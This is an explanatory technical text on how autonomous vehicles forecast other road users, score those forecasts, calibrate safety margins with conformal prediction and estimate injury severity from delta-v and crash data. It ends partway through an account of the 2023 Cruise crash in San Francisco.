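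Here $v$ is the driver's speed, $v_0$ the desired speed, $g$ the gap to the car ahead, and $g^*$ the desired gap. The desired gap depends on a minimum distance $g_0$, a preferred time gap $\tau$ and the closing speed $\Delta v$. The constants $\bar a$ and $b$ are the driver's usual maximum acceleration and comfortable braking rate, and $\delta$ sets how sharply acceleration falls as the driver approaches the desired speed.

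The hidden parameters can greatly change how hard a driver is predicted to brake. Suppose an autonomous car moves in 12 metres ahead of another driver, and both are travelling at 10 m/s. Let $v_0$ be 14 m/s, $\bar a$ 1.4 m/s², $g_0$ 2 metres and $\delta$ 4. A driver who accepts a one-second gap brakes at about 0.4 m/s², hardly more than lifting off the accelerator. A driver who wants two seconds brakes at 3.7 m/s². The sensors can't measure this preference directly, so the computer has to infer it from how the driver has behaved so far.

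Sunberg and Kochenderfer tested the idea on a simulated four-lane freeway, where a car had to cross from the rightmost lane to the leftmost within a set distance. They compared planners that inferred the hidden parameters with planners that treated all differences between drivers as random noise. Inferring the parameters typically halved the rate of unsafe situations or raised the success rate by 50%. The simulated drivers followed the same formulas that the planner used to predict them, but real drivers follow those formulas only roughly. The formulas never produce a collision, so the researchers counted hard braking instead. A planner therefore can't use such a model to estimate the probability of a crash, though it can use one to find smoother manoeuvres.

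### Neural networks with several futures

Many recent systems learn the forecast from recorded traffic. A neural network receives the road layout and the recent positions of everyone nearby, and outputs perhaps six possible paths for each road user. Each path $k$ has a probability $p_k$ and usually a spread around the predicted positions $\mu_k$:

$$P(y) = \sum_{k} p_k\, \mathcal{N}(y;\ \mu_k, \Sigma_k)$$

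If engineers trained such a network to output a single path with the smallest squared error, it would learn the average of all the outcomes. For a pedestrian at the kerb, that average lies between waiting and crossing, which is the same flaw as in a belief with a single peak. A common remedy is to have the network predict several paths, then adjust only the one closest to what actually happened and raise its probability. Over many examples, different paths come to match different outcomes.

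The probabilities are harder to learn than the paths. Each recording shows what one pedestrian did once, so the network can learn how often people step into the road only by grouping scenes it represents as similar. If it groups a child chasing a ball with adults waiting for a bus, it predicts that the child is as likely to step into the road as the adults are.

### Forecasts that depend on the car's own action

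Many planners forecast the other road users' movements once and then search for a path around them. This takes little computation, because the same forecast serves for every candidate path, but it ignores how the car's own actions affect the other road users. *ReactDrive* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a car that moves into the lane on its right. The move is safe if the driver in that lane slows down but leads to a collision if that driver keeps the same speed. An action-conditional forecast estimates how probable each response is for each action the car may take.

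Recorded traffic contains little direct evidence about alternative actions, because each scene shows one action and one outcome. In *BranchDrive*, Khanzada, Sridhar and Kwon (2026) therefore used a simulator to replay 606 scenes with 13 actions each, including braking, accelerating and steering either way at three strengths. Each alternative action lasted 2.5 seconds. Their best path-prediction model, which used both the recent history and the action, had an average position error of 2.20 metres, compared with 4.24 metres from the history alone and 4.90 from the action alone. These errors are for the car's own path, which depends on the car's action, so they are weaker evidence of how well a model can predict other people's responses.

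A network that takes the action as an input can still learn the wrong effect for it. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* that predicting what follows a recorded action is the same as predicting the effect of choosing it only if the action reveals nothing about the world beyond the recorded history. Human drivers often react to things that the recording does not capture. Suppose that 1,000 drivers each pass a parked van and that 20 of the vans hide a pedestrian. Fifteen of those 20 drivers notice the pedestrian and brake, and another 98 drivers brake for other reasons. A pedestrian is then present for 13% of the drivers who braked (15 of 113) but only 0.6% of those who did not (5 of 887). A network trained on these recordings could learn that braking makes pedestrians appear. To avoid this, designers need recordings that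 include what the drivers reacted to, or data in which the action did not depend on it, such as BranchDrive's simulated alternatives.

In the van example, the transition model gives a pedestrian who is present a probability of 0.01 of stepping out while the car passes. The probability of then hitting her is 0.8 if the car keeps its speed, 0.3 if it slows and 0.4 if it moves over. Multiplying these by the belief of 0.20 gives the following illustrative results:

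| Action | Hits the pedestrian | Hits an oncoming car |
|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 0.20 × 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.0016 | 0 |
| Slow down | 0.20 × 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.0006 | 0 |
| Move over | 0.20 × 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.0008 | 0.0002 |

Slowing down has the lowest probability of a collision, but the calculation assumes that she is equally likely to step out whatever the car does. She might take a slowing car as an invitation to cross. If that doubled the probability of her stepping out to 0.02, the probability of hitting her after slowing would be 0.0012. This is still lower than the collision probability for keeping speed, but slightly higher than the total of 0.0010 for moving over. A designer who leaves out her reaction would miss this change in the ranking.

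### The freezing robot problem

A cautious planner may find no acceptable path if it forecasts people's movements without accounting for how they respond to the robot. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) described this problem for robots in crowds. Once the surroundings become complex enough, the planner classifies every way forward as unsafe and the robot stops. The robot may also make needless detours or, as *Frozone* (2020) adds, move back and forth indefinitely. Trautman's later thesis, *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (2013), notes that a feasible path typically exists in these situations.

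One cause is that forecasts become less certain the further ahead they extend. For example, three people might be walking towards a robot in a hall 12 metres wide, at 2, 6 and 10 metres from the left wall. The standard deviation of each person's predicted sideways position grows by 0.3 metres per second, and the planner stays two standard deviations away from each person, plus 0.5 metres for the width of the bodies. One second into the forecast, each person blocks 2.2 metres of the hall's width, which leaves gaps between them. At 2.5 seconds, each blocks 4 metres, and together they block the full width. The planner then finds no path, although three people in a 12-metre hall leave plenty of room.

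More accurate forecasts would shrink the blocked areas, but *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) repeats an argument from earlier work that even perfect forecasts of each individual are not enough if the planner has no model of cooperation. Suppose people approach in a closed row, a metre apart. Even an exact forecast of where they would walk without the robot shows no gap wide enough for it, although two of them would move aside as the robot came closer. A car merging into dense traffic has the same difficulty. If it forecasts that the gaps between the other cars will stay the same length, it may wait at the end of the slip road until the traffic thins out.

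Trautman, Ma and colleagues, in *Robot navigation in dense human crowds*, argue that a robot can avoid freezing by anticipating cooperation. Their method, interacting Gaussian processes, starts with a separate forecast for the robot's path $r$ and each person's path $h_i$, and then reweights the combinations:

$$P(r,h_1,\dots,h_n) \propto \psi(r,h_1,\dots,h_n)\; P(r)\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(h_i)$$

The factor $\psi$ is close to 0 if any two paths come too near each other and close to 1 otherwise. Combinations in which someone makes way therefore become more probable, and the robot follows its own path from a probable combination. After an experiment with 488 runs in dense crowds, Trautman and colleagues concluded that a model of cooperation is critical for safe and efficient navigation.

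*Frozone* describes an attempt to reduce freezing without this assumption, in crowds of up to one person per square metre. Avoiding the assumption is worthwhile because the factor $\psi$ makes collisions improbable by definition, whether or not people actually pay attention. If a planner's model predicts that drivers will let the car in 95% of the time and they do so only 80% of the time, the car will encounter uncooperative drivers four times as often as predicted. A designer can reduce the danger by treating attention as a hidden variable, like intention, so that the forecast keeps some probability for a driver who has not noticed the car. The planner can then begin to merge slowly and pull back if the gap does not open.

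### How researchers score forecasts

Researchers usually score forecasts by position. The average displacement error is the mean distance between predicted and actual positions over the planning horizon, and the final displacement error is that distance at the end of the horizon. When a network outputs several paths, benchmarks often score only the path closest to the actual one.

A forecast can do well on these measures and still be useless for estimating risk. Suppose 10 of 1,000 pedestrians waiting at the kerb step out, and those 10 average 1.5 metres from the kerb over the forecast horizon. A model that always predicts waiting has an average error of 1.5 centimetres, but it gives zero probability to stepping out, the event that matters. A second model outputs both paths exactly, one for waiting and one for stepping out. If only the path closest to the pedestrian's actual path counts,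 this model's error is zero whether it gives stepping out a probability of 1% or 50%.

To test a forecast's probabilities, researchers need a score that depends on them, such as the logarithmic score $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability that the forecast gave to what actually happened. Lower scores are better. If 1% of pedestrians step out, a forecast of 0.01 has an average score of 0.056, a forecast of 0.001 averages 0.070, and a forecast of zero scores infinity if anyone steps out. The Brier score, which averages the squared difference between forecast and outcome, is much less sensitive to this kind of underestimate. It gives 0.0099 for the correct forecast and 0.00998 for the one that is ten times too low.

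An error of this size can change which action looks better. In the van example, moving over has a lower total collision probability than keeping speed, 0.0010 against 0.0016. If the step-out probability were 0.001 instead of 0.01, keeping speed would have the lower total, 0.00016 against 0.00028. The risk to the pedestrian would fall, but moving over would still carry the same risk from oncoming traffic.

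Unfamiliar places make such errors more likely. A detector's confidence can become miscalibrated in a new city, as the test from Boston to Singapore showed, and forecasts also depend on local habits. Suppose a network learned from streets where drivers rarely stop for waiting pedestrians and 1% of those pedestrians step out. In a town where drivers usually stop, 5% might step out. The network's estimates of the danger to pedestrians would be five times too low, but the average position error of a forecast that everybody waits would rise only from 1.5 to 7.5 centimetres. Constant-velocity forecasts do not learn local habits, so they cannot misapply them elsewhere, but they also cannot use them where they would improve the forecast.

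### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a method for adding a margin of error to any forecast, including one with unreliable probabilities. The designer sets aside $n$ recorded scenes that the network has not trained on and measures the largest distance between the forecast path and the actual path in each. To get a region that contains the next path with probability of at least $1-\alpha$, the designer sorts these errors and takes the one at position

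$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil.$$

With 99 scenes and α = 0.1, this is the 90th smallest error. If that error is 1.2 metres, the software draws a margin of 1.2 metres around every new forecast path.

The guarantee relies on the new scene coming from the same source as the 99 old ones. Its error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. The scenes must be exchangeable, which means that their joint probability would be the same in any order. The guarantee holds even if the forecast is bad or the errors are not normally distributed, but a bad forecast gets a wider margin.

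The guarantee holds only on average across all scenes. If 1% of waiting pedestrians step out, a region that contains only the pavement can satisfy a 99% guarantee and still miss every pedestrian who steps out. Stricter guarantees need more data, and a 99.9% region requires at least 999 recorded scenes. Designers can calibrate separately for groups such as children or people near parked vans, but each group then needs enough recordings.

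Exchangeability can fail because the car uses the margins to choose its path. Suppose the calibration scenes come from a car that passed pedestrians at 3 metres, and 90% of the forecast errors were below 1.2 metres. The planner then uses a margin of 1.2 metres, and the car passes much closer. Some pedestrians now step back or hurry across, which they had no reason to do before, and perhaps only 75% of the errors are below 1.2 metres. The designer can recalibrate on the new data, but the wider margin makes the car keep its distance again, so those data no longer represent how pedestrians respond. A fixed margin is valid only if at least 90% of the errors fall below it when the car plans with that margin.

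One correction adjusts the margin while the car drives. After each forecast, the software updates its working error rate:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \eta\,(\alpha - m_t)$$

Here $m_t$ is 1 if the actual path left the region and 0 if it did not, and $\eta$ is a small step size. Each miss lowers $\alpha_t$ and widens the next region. The update keeps the long-run share of misses near the target even if people's behaviour changes. But the region widens only after a miss, and that miss may have involved a pedestrian in front of the car.

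Khanzada and colleagues used a model that predicted both the path and how close the car would come to other road users, and the distance predictions were good enough to improve the ranking of the 13 actions. They then added a rule for when the car could safely depart from its normal action, using a safety margin calibrated on separate data. The margin covered the actual errors well but, as in the crowded hall, was so wide that it left the planner without a choice. The rule rejected every alternative action, so the car would never have braked or steered differently from its normal plan.

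### World models

Since 2025, much research has gone into world models, which are neural networks that predict the whole future scene for a given action, as video or as a three-dimensional grid of occupied space. A planner could use one as its transition model by generating a future for each action and checking it for collisions. This requires the predicted scene to respond correctly to the action, and realistic images alone are not evidence that it does.

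Bae and Kim (2026), in *Do Occupancy World Models Really Follow Actions?*, tested one part of this. They took 150 recorded scenes and replaced the path that the car had driven with others, some common in the training data, some rare and some outside the usual range. The correct answer was the recorded future as seen from the new path. They scored the overlap between predicted and correct cells, averaged over types of object, where 100 is perfect:

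| Model | Common path | Rare path | Unfamiliar path |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOME | 23.2 | 11.8 | 7.9 |
| COME | 31.8 | 21.3 | 16.0 |
| I²-World | 34.8 | 32.2 | 23.1 |
| ReCast (Bae and Kim's model) | 37.8 | 34.6 | 31.1 |
| Last observed scene, shifted | 36.2 | 35.6 | 35.9 |

The usual test compares models on paths that the cars actually drove. I²-World was more accurate than ReCast on this test, so anyone relying on it would have chosen the model that handles unfamiliar actions less well. ReCast handles them better because it uses geometry to calculate where each part of the scene should be after the car moves, instead of learning this from examples.

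The method in the last row involves no learning. It shifts the last observed scene to fit the car's new position, as if everything else stood still, and it beats all four models on rare and unfamiliar paths. The test favours this method because nobody in it reacts to the car's new path. Shifting also cannot predict anything in areas the sensors have not yet covered, such as the strip behind the van. Still, the learned models often got wrong what simple geometry could have predicted.

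A more dangerous error is failing to predict a collision. Public driving data contain almost no collisions, because the drivers who recorded them nearly always avoided one. In *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), a team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison gave two world models, Vista and GEM, images from 100 real accidents and the path the car had driven. Half a second before impact, Vista generated a collision in 9% of the scenes and GEM in 12%. In most of the other videos, the car left its given path or the gap to the other vehicle stopped closing, and in some the other vehicle vanished.

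The team then trained a model on ordinary driving and about 6,200 clips of crashes, and it generated the collision in 86% of the scenes. It also generated collisions in 8% of harmless clips from the same collection of dashcam videos, compared with 2% for the other two models. In clips from ordinary driving data, the rate was no more than 1%. Even 1% is high for a planner, because if one clip in 10,000 really led to a collision, more than 99% of the predicted collisions would be false. The model is much better at showing what an imminent crash looks like, but the share of its videos that contain a crash can't be used as the probability of a crash.

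The same team also tested whether these predictions lead to better choices. In six trials, they moved a pedestrian dummy across the path of a research van, sometimes from behind a parked vehicle. A human drove the van at low speed, and the models chose whether to continue or brake based on the recorded images. While the dummy was crossing, the new model chose braking every time and Vista only 30% of the time. Before the dummy moved, Vista correctly continued every time and the new model 90% of the time. The new model's three errors were all early braking in the last image before the crossing began. These results are encouraging, but six trials with one dummy are too few to measure reliability.

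Other work concentrates on how people react to the car. Wang and colleagues' model, ReactDrive, first predicts the positions and speeds of other road users from recent images and the car's planned path, then generates a video to match. It reduced the average position error of other road users by 9.6% on one dataset and 25.5% on another, compared with the best earlier model they tested. Human judges preferred its reactions in 96% of 623 comparisons, though a reaction can look plausible without being the one that would have happened. ReactDrive also predicts only one response to each action, which is a drawback for estimating risk. If a driver yields nine times out of ten, the model can predict either that the driver yields or that the driver doesn't, but not how likely each is.

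Hu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Making the World React Realistically*, trained simulated drivers to react as real drivers do on average. They compared how soon a collision would have occurred when a driver began to react, how hard the driver braked or accelerated, and the relative speed at the end. In 288 difficult scenarios, the difference between the simulated and real distributions was 85% smaller than with the best earlier model. This comparison is closer to what a transition model needs because it concerns how often each reaction occurs. But the overall distribution can match even if the simulated drivers brake hard in the wrong situations.

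Even with an accurate world model, probabilities as small as those beside the van would be hard to estimate. In 10,000 generated futures, keeping speed would lead to about 16 collisions and moving over to about 10, and chance alone would vary these counts by 3 or 4. In Zhang, Cui and colleagues' experiments, Vista needed about 47 seconds on one graphics processor to generate a short clip, so 10,000 clips for a single action would take more than five days. A planner can avoid nearly all of this computation by generating only futures in which the pedestrian steps out and multiplying the share of hits by 0.20 × 0.01. The Wisconsin team's model makes this possible in principle, because one can prescribe how another road user moves. The model would then estimate how often the car hits her once she is in the road, but the 0.01 probability that she steps out would have to come from a separate model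 of pedestrian behaviour.

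## Estimating how badly a collision would injure people

In the van example, the probability of a collision with the pedestrian is 0.0016 if the autonomous vehicle keeps its speed and 0.0006 if it slows down. These probabilities include all collisions, whether they cause a bruise or a death. To turn them into risks, the computer has to estimate the harm in each possible collision. It may have to do this for several collisions on each of many planned paths before the next sensor reading, so designers use short formulas with few inputs, which they fit to records of past crashes.

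### Scales of injury

Crash researchers grade injuries on the Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS), mainly by how much they threaten life: 1 is minor, 2 moderate, 3 serious, 4 severe, 5 critical and 6 beyond treatment. The highest grade among a person's injuries is their maximum AIS, or MAIS. In *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) measure the harm from a collision by the probability of a MAIS3+ injury, which means that the person's worst injury is at least serious, such as a broken thigh bone. Multiplying this by the probability of the collision gives the overall probability of an injury at least that serious.

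Every measure of this kind implies a set of weights $w_k$ for the grades:

$$H = \sum_{k=1}^{6} w_k\, P(\text{MAIS} = k)$$

For MAIS3+, the weights are 0 for grades 1 and 2 and 1 for grades 3 to 6. In practice, this threshold treats death, a lifelong disability and a broken thigh as equally bad, although Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately did not decide whether death is worse than a lifelong disability. Suppose two collisions each have a 0.5 probability of causing a serious injury, but one kills 2% of the people involved and the other 20% (illustrative numbers). A planner that uses MAIS3+ would rate them as equally harmful. A planner that uses the probability of death would choose the less deadly one, but would give no weight to an injury that leaves a survivor permanently unable to walk.

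MAIS also ignores the number of injuries. Someone with one serious injury gets the same grade as someone with four.

### Being injured and being worse off

In ordinary speech, to harm people often means to make them worse off than they would otherwise have been. On this counterfactual definition, an injury is not always a harm. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) gives the example of Bob, whose autonomous car detects a stationary car ahead on a highway. His car will hit it in 8 seconds, but Bob has to be given 10 seconds to take over, so the software steers into the safety fence, which injures him. Doing nothing would have injured him much more severely, so compared with that outcome the software did not harm him. Bob replies that with a warning he could have swerved around the stationary car and escaped unhurt, and compared with that outcome the software did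 harm him.

A simple comparison also gives the wrong answer when a second danger would have caused the same harm anyway. In another of their examples, a military drone bombs a refugee camp that a rebel group was about to destroy. The refugees are no worse off than they would have been without the bombing, yet the drone clearly harmed them.

Under Beckers and colleagues' definition, an event harms a person if the outcome is worse for them than a default level of well-being and the event, as opposed to some alternative, caused that worse outcome. People may disagree about the right default, but Beckers and colleagues regard this as an advantage because it shows what a dispute such as Bob's is about. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) objects that their definition can attribute harm to harmless actions. Almost any alternative can serve as the comparison, so the definition in effect uses the one that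 makes the harm look largest.

The definition of harm can reverse a planner's ranking of actions. Suppose that in 10,000 similar encounters, keeping course would seriously injure three pedestrians, while moving over would injure one of those three and an oncoming driver. Moving over is better if the planner counts injuries, because it causes two instead of three. Now suppose the planner treats keeping course as the default and counts only people who end up worse off than they would under that default. Keeping course then harms nobody, by definition, and moving over harms the driver, so keeping course ranks higher. If the planner also counts the two pedestrians who escape injury as benefits, moving over ranks higher again, because subtracting the default's injuries from every action's total cannot change the order.

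A court deciding who should pay for an injury needs to compare what happened with what would have happened under a default. A planner designed to minimize injuries can add up the expected injuries for each action, without predicting the outcome under a default.

### Delta-v

A crash injures people in a vehicle mostly because the vehicle changes speed abruptly while their bodies keep moving. Crash researchers therefore use delta-v, the change in a vehicle's velocity during the collision, to predict injury. Geisslinger and colleagues calculate it for vehicle A, which collides with vehicle B, as

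$$\Delta v_A = v_{\text{rel}}\,\frac{m_B}{m_A + m_B}, \qquad v_{\text{rel}} = \sqrt{v_A^2 - 2\,v_A v_B \cos\alpha + v_B^2}$$

where $m$ is mass, $v$ is speed and $\alpha$ is the angle between the two directions of travel. The term $v_{\text{rel}}$ is the speed of one vehicle relative to the other. The fraction divides that speed between them, and the lighter vehicle gets the larger share.

Suppose a 1,500 kg car collides with a 2,500 kg delivery van. In a head-on collision at 10 m/s (36 km/h) each, the angle is 180 degrees, so the relative speed is 20 m/s. The car's delta-v is 2,500/4,000 × 20 = 12.5 m/s, and the van's is 1,500/4,000 × 20 = 7.5 m/s. The table adds two other collisions:

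| Collision | Relative speed | Delta-v of the car | Delta-v of the van |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head-on, both at 10 m/s | 20 m/s | 12.5 m/s | 7.5 m/s |
| At right angles, both at 10 m/s | 14.1 m/s | 8.8 m/s | 5.3 m/s |
| Van at 14 m/s runs into the back of the car at 10 m/s | 4 m/s | 2.5 m/s | 1.5 m/s |

The formula follows from the conservation of momentum if the two vehicles move together after the impact. *Ethical decision making for autonomous vehicles* (de Moura, Chatila and colleagues, 2020) makes the same assumption for collisions between vehicles. Real vehicles bounce apart a little. If they separate at 20% of the speed at which they met, each vehicle's delta-v rises by 20%, and the car's becomes 15 m/s in the head-on case. If the vehicles only scrape along each other's sides, delta-v is much smaller than the formula gives.

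De Moura and colleagues assume that a pedestrian hit by a car takes on the car's full speed and that the car loses none. The formula gives nearly the same result. If a 1,500 kg car hits a standing 75 kg person, the person's delta-v is 95% of the car's speed and the car's is 5%. Researchers can therefore describe injuries to pedestrians by impact speed alone.

### From delta-v to the probability of injury

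Geisslinger and colleagues convert delta-v into harm with a logistic function:

$$H = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,c_0 - c_1 \Delta v - c_{\text{area}}}}$$

The constant $c_0$ sets how likely a serious injury is at low speeds, and $c_1$ sets how quickly the probability rises with delta-v. The term $c_{\text{area}}$ depends on which part of the vehicle the impact strikes. The function was fitted separately for people with a vehicle around them and for people without one, such as pedestrians and cyclists, using data from the Crash Report Sampling System, a collection of police-reported crashes kept by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

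Their article does not print the coefficients, so this example uses illustrative values for people in cars: $c_0$ is 4.45, $c_1$ is 0.1 per km/h and $c_{\text{area}}$ is 0. If two cars of equal mass collide head-on at 36 km/h each, both have a delta-v of 36 km/h, and each driver has a 0.30 probability of a serious injury. If the oncoming vehicle is the 2,500 kg van instead, the car's delta-v is 45 km/h and the van's is 27 km/h. The probability rises to 0.51 for the car's driver and falls to 0.15 for the van's driver.

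For a pedestrian, an illustrative curve by impact speed $v$ in km/h is

$$H(v) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,4.16 - 0.0924\,v}}$$

| Impact speed | Probability of serious injury |
|---|---|
| 15 km/h | 0.06 |
| 30 km/h | 0.20 |
| 45 km/h | 0.50 |
| 60 km/h | 0.80 |

The curve is steepest in the middle, around the speeds of city traffic, where a little braking before the impact reduces the probability most. At 0 km/h the curve still gives a probability of 0.015, although a stationary car cannot run into anyone. A planner that compares very small risks would need to correct this.

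Other measures of severity leave out the shape of this curve. De Moura and colleagues multiply delta-v by a coefficient for how vulnerable the road user is:

$$h = c_{\text{vul}} \cdot \|\Delta v\|$$

With a fixed coefficient, harm is proportional to delta-v, so the measure assigns 1.5 times as much harm to a pedestrian hit at 45 km/h as to one hit at 30 km/h. On the illustrative curve, a serious injury is 2.5 times as likely at the higher speed, so the proportional measure would undervalue slowing down in that range. De Moura and colleagues use this measure only when every available action leads to a collision.

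*Risk Estimation for Automated Driving* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) uses kinetic energy to measure severity in its worked example, and its method can assign a different severity to each pair of colliding body sections. Kinetic energy ranks a single vehicle's impact speeds in the right order, but it is less suitable for comparing different vehicles. A 15-tonne lorry has ten times the kinetic energy of a 1.5-tonne car at the same speed, but the formula gives a pedestrian almost the same delta-v, 99.5% of the vehicle's speed for the lorry and 95% for the car. A lorry's flat front and large wheels can still make it more dangerous, but kinetic energy does not measure either.

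Some researchers estimate impact speed but not injury. Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat (2026), in *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated emergencies at a T-junction and found that evasive steering lowered the average remaining impact speed from 18.9 km/h with emergency braking alone to 9.0 km/h. But average speed does not determine how many people get hurt. Suppose one manoeuvre always hits a pedestrian at 20 km/h, while another avoids half of the collisions and hits the pedestrian at 40 km/h in the rest. Both average 20 km/h, but on the illustrative curve the probability of serious injury is 0.09 for the first manoeuvre and 0.19 for the second.

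Arab and colleagues also divide losses into reversible and irreversible, and count both property damage and human injury as irreversible. That classification alone doesn't distinguish a dented door from a broken spine. Geisslinger and colleagues leave property damage out of their harm estimate, reasoning that personal injury clearly takes priority.

### How certain an injury curve is

A single fitted curve looks equally reliable at every speed, but the data behind it usually are not. Suppose researchers have records of 200 pedestrians hit at about 30 km/h, of whom 40 suffered serious injuries. The estimated probability is 0.20. With $n$ people and an estimated probability $p$, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

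$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

which here runs from 0.14 to 0.26. If they have only 20 records at about 60 km/h, with 16 serious injuries, the estimate is 0.80 and the interval runs from 0.62 to 0.98. Fitting one curve to all the crashes narrows these intervals, because the records at each speed also inform the estimates at the others. But the narrower intervals are valid only if the logistic function has the right shape.

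Impact speeds are also uncertain, since investigators often have to reconstruct them from skid marks, vehicle damage and how far the impact threw the pedestrian. Random errors in these speeds flatten the fitted risk curve, because some slow impacts are recorded as fast and some fast ones as slow. If the true speeds have a standard deviation of 15 km/h and the errors have a standard deviation of 7.5 km/h, the estimated slope will be roughly a fifth too low. The curve then overstates the danger at low speeds and understates it at high speeds.

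Police officers generally judge an injury by what they can see at the roadside, whereas an AIS grade requires a medical diagnosis. Officers may therefore underrate internal bleeding or overrate a shallow head wound. A model that predicts MAIS3+ from police data has to convert between the police scale and AIS, which introduces further error.

### How missing crashes distort the curve

Police hear about most crashes with serious injuries, but many pedestrians who get only a bruise never report the crash. Suppose cars hit 1,000 pedestrians at 30 km/h and seriously injure 200. If the police record 95% of the serious cases and half of the milder ones, their files contain 190 serious cases and 400 milder ones. The probability of serious injury then appears to be 190/590, or 0.32, instead of 0.20.

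A logistic model makes it easy to calculate this bias. If $r_{\text{serious}}$ and $r_{\text{mild}}$ are the shares of serious and milder cases that the police record, then

$$\text{recorded odds} = \text{true odds} \times \frac{r_{\text{serious}}}{r_{\text{mild}}}$$

In the example, selective recording multiplies the odds of serious injury in the recorded data by 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. If the same shares apply at every speed, $c_0$ falls by ln 1.9, or 0.64, and the slope $c_1$ does not change. The model then overestimates the harm, but its estimate of how speed affects the odds is still correct.

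The error is worse when recording also depends on speed. A pedestrian who walks away from a slow collision is probably less likely to call the police than one who walks away from a fast one. Suppose the police record a quarter of the milder cases at 30 km/h and half at 45 km/h:

| | 30 km/h | 45 km/h | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All collisions | 0.20 | 0.50 | 2.5 |
| Half of the milder cases recorded at both speeds | 0.32 | 0.66 | 2.0 |
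| A quarter recorded at 30 km/h, half at 45 km/h | 0.49 | 0.66 | 1.3 |

With the data in the last row, slowing from 45 to 30 km/h would seem to prevent only about a quarter of the serious injuries, when it prevents 60%. A planner that relied on this curve would underestimate the benefit of slowing down beside the van.

Researchers can correct the bias by weighting each record by the inverse of its probability of being recorded. With the first set of shares, each recorded serious case counts as 1/0.95 people and each recorded milder case as two, which restores the original 200 and 800. To calculate these weights, researchers need to know how many crashes are missing, which they cannot learn from police files. Hospital admissions help them estimate the number of missing serious injuries, but many people with bruises are missing from hospital records too.

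Crash records can also be biased by which seats were occupied. Geisslinger and colleagues found that their database was biased against front-seat passengers, and corrected this by making the effects of impacts on the left and right sides symmetrical. A likely reason is that the passenger seat is often empty, so impacts on that side injure fewer people. A planner using the uncorrected data would treat the passenger side as safer to expose to a collision, even when someone is sitting there.

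Researchers may also lack data for the type of collision they want to predict. De Moura and colleagues wanted injury curves that took account of collision angle, vehicle mass and type of road user, but such detailed data are hard to find, so they used curves for the risk of death, mostly from frontal collisions. A car's front has more material to absorb an impact than its doors, so a frontal curve would probably understate the danger of a side impact at the same delta-v.

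### What the vehicle cannot know

Sensors can't detect some of the factors that affect how badly a collision would injure someone. A camera may show that a pedestrian is an adult, but not that she has brittle bones. It can seldom show whether people in an oncoming car are wearing seat belts, or whether a child is asleep on the back seat.

The usual answer is to use the average risk across pedestrians. Suppose 80% of the pedestrians on a street are robust, with a 0.14 probability of serious injury at 30 km/h, and 20% are frail, with a probability of 0.44. The average of 0.20 correctly predicts the total number of serious injuries on that street, though it is too high for robust pedestrians and too low for frail ones. Outside a care home, where half of the pedestrians might be frail, the average would be 0.29. A designer could use the higher figure there without having the software judge how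 frail any particular person is.

The point of impact is also uncertain. In the earlier constant-velocity example, the pedestrian's predicted position had a standard deviation of 0.36 metres after one second. An error of that size can determine whether the middle of the car or only its corner hits her, and whether her head strikes the windscreen or the much stiffer frame around it. The computer can average over the possible points of impact, but it cannot reliably predict the actual one a second ahead.

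Events after the first impact are even harder to predict. The collision may throw a pedestrian clear of traffic or into another lane, and an ambulance may take five minutes or thirty to arrive. Injury curves include the effects of these events only as an average over recorded crashes.

### What designers leave out on purpose

Designers also choose to leave out some information that a vehicle could obtain, at least roughly. Geisslinger and colleagues exclude age, gender and measures of quality of life from their harm model, citing the recommendations of ethics committees and, in many countries, the law. A camera can often distinguish a child from an adult, and age affects how well a body withstands an impact, so leaving out age makes their model somewhat less accurate.

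Another reason to leave information out of the harm estimate is that using it could discourage people from protecting themselves. If the software could detect seat belts and gave belted drivers a lower estimate of harm, it would sometimes choose to collide with the car whose driver wears one. Drivers who wore belts would then bear more of the risk, and the same applies to people who wear helmets. This argument concerns other road users' protection. A vehicle can detect whether its own passengers are wearing belts, and could wait to set off until they are.

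De Moura and colleagues count each vehicle as one road user, however many passengers it carries, and do not consider other pedestrians close to the one the autonomous vehicle may hit. Sensors can count the pedestrians in a group, though often not the people in another vehicle. A planner that ignores the number of pedestrians treats hitting five people as no worse than hitting one.

A characteristic left out of the formula can still influence its results. Suppose older people mostly cross quiet streets, where cars drive slowly, so a large share of the pedestrians hit at low speeds are old. A curve fitted without age will then overstate how dangerous low speeds are for everyone else, because it includes the older people's injuries without adjusting for their age. To avoid this, researchers can include age when they fit the model and then average the results over the same population at every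 speed. The car's software would still not need to know anyone's age.

For the van example, the illustrative harm estimates are:

| Action | Pedestrian, if the car hits her | Each driver, if the car hits the oncoming car |
|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 0.5 | no such collision |
| Slow down | 0.2 | no such collision |
| Move over | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Each number is the probability of a MAIS3+ injury if the collision happens. The first column corresponds to impact speeds of 45 km/h and 30 km/h on the pedestrian curve. Moving over does not reduce the harm to the pedestrian, because the car still passes at full speed. The two drivers have the same estimate because the cars in the example have equal mass and carry one person each.

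### The crash in San Francisco

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then drove on with her trapped underneath. Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering firm, to reconstruct the crash, and filed a partly redacted copy of the firm's report with the California Public Utilities Commission (Cruise, 2024).

The pedestrian crossed the taxi's lane against a red signal and stopped in the next lane, where a Nissan with a human driver struck her at about 35 km/h and threw her into the taxi's path. The taxi hit her at 30 km/h, ran over her with its left front wheel, and stopped 1.78 seconds after first touching her. It started moving again a twentieth of a second later and dragged her about 6 metres, at up to 12 km/h, before its final stop.

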